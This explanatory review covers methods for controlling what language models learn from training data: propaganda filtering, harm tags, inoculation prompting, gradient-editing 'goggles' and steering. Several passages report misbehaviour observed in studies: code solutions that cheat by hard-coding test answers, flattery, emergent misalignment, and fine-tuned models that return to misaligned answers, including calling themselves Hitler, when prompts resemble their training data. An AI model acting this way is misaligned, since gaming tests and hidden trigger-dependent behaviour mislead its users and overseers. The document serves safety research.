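The Latvian company Tilde filtered its training data by both website and topic to try to keep Russian state propaganda out of an open model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). As far as the researchers know, nobody had done this before for a language model.

The developers first blocked whole web domains, whatever language the pages were in. The blocklists covered outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to influence language models than human readers.

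Blocking a domain does not remove copies of its text on other sites, and Waight and colleagues found most of the official wording in their Chinese data in such copies. Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian data after blocking the listed domains, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they shared. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, removing about 5% of the Russian documents.

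The developers filtered only the Russian text by topic because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts speech about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore likely to give the state's view, whereas people writing in the model's other languages can mostly disagree in public.

Nobody has measured whether the filtering worked. Bergmanis and colleagues ran no tests for political bias and warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They point out that most of the model's languages have no suitable tests, and that training a second model of this size would cost too much. Researchers could still learn from a smaller experiment in Russian alone. They could train one small model on the filtered data and another on data with a random 5% of the Russian documents removed, then ask both about the war.

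Critics could object that this kind of filtering imposes the developer's own political judgment. Bergmanis and colleagues answer that the law requires them to block sanctioned sites, but this doesn't justify the topic filter, which was their own choice. Deleting everything about the war also deletes what Russian journalists in exile have written against it, and the team accepts that it may have lost cultural nuance from sources such as forums. Keeping all the text would not be neutral either, because censors have already influenced what people publish. That influence is a good reason to correct the imbalance, but a weaker reason to remove both sides of the argument.

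A more precise filter would separate propaganda from text about propaganda. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) does something similar for harmful content, using a classifier that distinguishes pages about a harmful topic from pages that are themselves toxic. Someone would still have to decide what counts as propaganda, but others could check those decisions against labelled examples.

Studies of filtering have produced conflicting results. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing text about AI made misaligned choices less common. But Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that a model trained only on the safest web pages complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on all the pages. They suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any.

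### Tagging harmful text

A developer can tag a harmful passage instead of deleting it. Unlike a web address, which identifies a page's source, this kind of tag records the developer's judgment of the text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues marked each segment of the pretraining text as good or bad according to a preference score. Maini and colleagues report that the resulting models, with around 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models that had learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

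Maini and colleagues extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 for potential harm. In unsafe passages, the researchers inserted copies of a special warning token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Learning to predict the token from the surrounding text trained the model to recognise harmful passages. When the model writes, a search procedure discards the half of the possible continuations after which the warning token is most likely to come next.

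The full method also uses rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals, and educational text about why certain behaviour is wrong. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the researchers fine-tuned each model on mathematics problems, which tends to undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All pages, unmodified | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
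| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, including tags | 8.4% |

A model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained on the tags only in fine-tuning still complied about 30% of the time. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags have to be there from the start. That may be right, but their comparison model, which complied 8% of the time, also seems to have been trained on the rewritten pages and refusals, so the timing of the tags probably explains only part of the difference.

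The main drawback is that the developer has to choose what to tag before the phase of training that takes the most computation. Castillo and colleagues try to avoid this by labelling each stretch of about 256 tokens with many features at once, drawn from a vocabulary of 844. The features enter the model through a separate channel that the text can't change. When an attacker added text to the prompt to cancel the steering, their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of the effect, while Qwen2.5 3B, steered by an ordinary prompt, kept 26%. But labelling takes a lot of computation. They reused a small dataset for several passes, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

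### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the fine-tuning prompts but not the replies. Suppose a developer has requests x and example replies y, and a model can learn something useful from the replies but they also show a bad habit. The developer rewrites each request x as x′, which asks for the bad habit, trains the model on the pairs (x′, y), and then uses the model with ordinary requests.

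Two teams developed the method at the same time, and both titled their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but it reliably answered in French when the researchers had added the instruction to the Spanish half. A developer could similarly apply the method to a single source in a training mixture.

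Tan and colleagues also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. The content of the instruction matters. One that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not.

Researchers suggest that adding an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour makes the reply less surprising. The penalty for reply y is then lower with the instruction, −log p(y | x′), than without it, −log p(y | x), so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The persona selection model leads to a similar prediction. If the prompt asks for flawed code, an obliging programmer will write it about as often as a malicious one, so the flaws are little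 evidence of malice.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful part of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and use proper code syntax without adopting the cheating. The method also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

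Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But small changes in wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. In two of six models, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked. The developer also has to know in advance what the bad behaviour is.

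*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before post-training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the misalignment rate on similar questions was 21% with the method and 49% without it. On other questions, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

### When the behaviour comes back

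A model trained in this way may have learned to behave badly only when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten more models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the prompt, the models in which inoculation had worked called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the behaviour back.

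Mixing bad data with good data has the same weakness. In one experiment, 90% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. At most 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When prompts asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, 25% of answers were misaligned. The rate for these prompts was still 22% when insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data.

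The model seems to use features of the prompt as clues to which part of its training data is relevant. This makes source labels useful, but it also lets a bad source keep its influence in prompts that resemble it. When the inoculation prompt returned, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on another model's responses, and 11.6% still were after training on its own. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which is to train the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

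### Editing what a document teaches

A developer might want a model to know that a story exists and that it is fictional, but labelling the story as fictional in the training document has little effect. Mayne and colleagues call this negation neglect. In their experiments, models came to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres, although every document about the win began and ended with a warning that the story was untrue.

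Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, leaves the documents unannotated and changes the training gradient. The experiments used Qwen3-8B with its original weights fixed. Training adjusted only a small added set of weights, called an adapter. At each adapted layer, a small network (the "goggles") takes the layer's input, the gradient and the adapter's current output, and computes a correction r:

edited gradient = ordinary gradient + r

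The adapter then trains on the edited gradient. The goggles are not needed after training, so the finished model works like any other model with an adapter.

To train the goggles, Penman first had Qwen answer questions about invented documents, with a prompt saying the documents were fictional. Penman then trained a copy of Qwen on the same documents through the goggles, without that prompt. Penman adjusted the goggles until the copy's answers were similar to the prompted model's, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. The training used about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects and four larger sets from Mayne and colleagues.

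The table shows how often models treated new false claims as fictional. In-context distillation, an alternative, trains the model directly on the answers of a copy that was told in its prompt that the documents are fictional.

| Claims | Annotated as fiction, no goggles | Goggles, no annotation | In-context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 94% | 95% |
| An invented dentist | 0% | 76% | 100% |
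| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 89% | Not tested |
| 50 other invented subjects | 12% | 94% | Not tested |

Penman's summary figures are about 9% for annotation and 91% for goggles. The 91% appears to include a second version of the goggles, since the version in the table averages 88%. Either figure is a very large improvement over annotation. Models trained on the documents without annotation rejected the claims at least about as often as models trained on the annotated ones, so the written warnings did not help.

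In the second version, the model learned that the documents were test material from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It named this source 79% of the time when it rejected claims about the dentist, and never when it answered neutral questions. In the Sheeran test, which also included questions that did not raise the claim, the figure was 10%. Training can therefore give a model a record of a claim's source that the model can later report. No study has found that ordinary pretraining does this. But the developer chooses what the record contains, and it may be false.

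In-context distillation did at least as well as goggles on the two claims where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject. Goggles need about 190 hours of GPU time for each combination of model, adapter design and message, but then work on new documents without further preparation. They stop working if the model trains at a lower learning rate than the goggles did. Penman tested them on only one model and only on factual claims. Whether they could stop a model from copying bad behaviour is an open question.

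A written instruction works for behaviour, but a written warning fails for facts. One possible reason is that an inoculation prompt makes the reply easier to predict, while a warning doesn't help the model predict the details of a false story. The model still has to learn those details, and the easiest way may be to store them as ordinary facts. Penman also cites a result from Mayne and colleagues that fits this explanation: labelling bad behaviour as forbidden did almost nothing to stop models from learning it. Such a label makes the behaviour harder to predict, which is the opposite of an inoculation prompt's effect.

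### Does steering change more than style?

After training, a developer could try to find a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted source and subtract it. No published study appears to have done this for a particular source and then measured the model's beliefs or values. Language steering can switch the language of a text, and steering along persona directions can make a model malicious, but steering along a newspaper's direction might change only the tone and layout.

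The usual scores for steering don't show whether it changes a model's answers or only its style. Castillo and colleagues had a language model rate whether each response contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A model could get full marks for writing like a state newspaper while giving the same answers as before to factual and political questions.

A better test would use tasks where style has little effect, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations that depend on a disputed fact. If steering towards a newspaper changed the result of a calculation, it would have affected more than the wording. Even then, the model might be imitating what the newspaper would say. To check for this, the researchers could ask the model what the newspaper claims and, separately, what is true, and see whether both answers change.

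Steering that changes a model's values may also change ones the developer meant to leave alone. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models on responses that expressed one of 15 values, such as honesty or curiosity. Training on one value also increased the expression of others, sometimes contrasting ones, and every value made the models' language more flattering and human-like. These changes came from training, but steering could have similar side effects if a model represents values in overlapping directions.

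### What would show that control worked?

The methods differ most in what a developer has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the developer must identify | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Unwanted websites or topics | Loss of useful text | Misses copies, and can make a model less safe |
| Harm tags | Harmful passages | Scoring all the pretraining text | The developer must choose the tags before pretraining |
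| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted behaviour | Very little | The behaviour can return in similar prompts |
| Goggles | Documents to treat as fiction | About 190 GPU hours for each version | Fails at lower learning rates |
| Steering | A direction for the source | Labelled examples of the source | No test of its effect on beliefs |

Inoculation prompting is the easiest method to try for a known behaviour in fine-tuning data. For false claims in known documents, goggles and in-context distillation have the best results so far. Neither helps much against propaganda that a developer has not found, and filters and tags will also miss it.

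To show that any of these methods worked, a developer would need a probe, a causal test and a behavioural test. The expected probe result depends on the method. Tags and goggles should make marked text easier to distinguish from other text in the model's activations, because they teach the model to treat it differently. Filtering might make this harder, although a model can still learn to recognise propaganda from similar text that the filter missed. The developer should train a new probe on the finished model, since an old one could fail merely because the model now stores the same information in another form.

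The causal test has two parts. The first is to train a second model in the same way but without the control, which would show whether the control caused the change in behaviour. Castillo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two models of about 400 million parameters. The second part is to ablate the direction the probe found, which would show whether the model relies on it. If a model trained with goggles then began to present the fictional claims as true, the direction would be part of what kept them marked as fiction.

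The behavioural test should use sources that were not used to design the control. For a propaganda filter, the developer could set aside several state outlets before drawing up the blocklist and topic clusters, then ask about claims that only those outlets made. The questions should be in several languages, and some should imitate the wording and layout of the unwanted source. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard questions but failed when the prompt resembled their training data, so a test without such prompts could miss most of what the model had learned.
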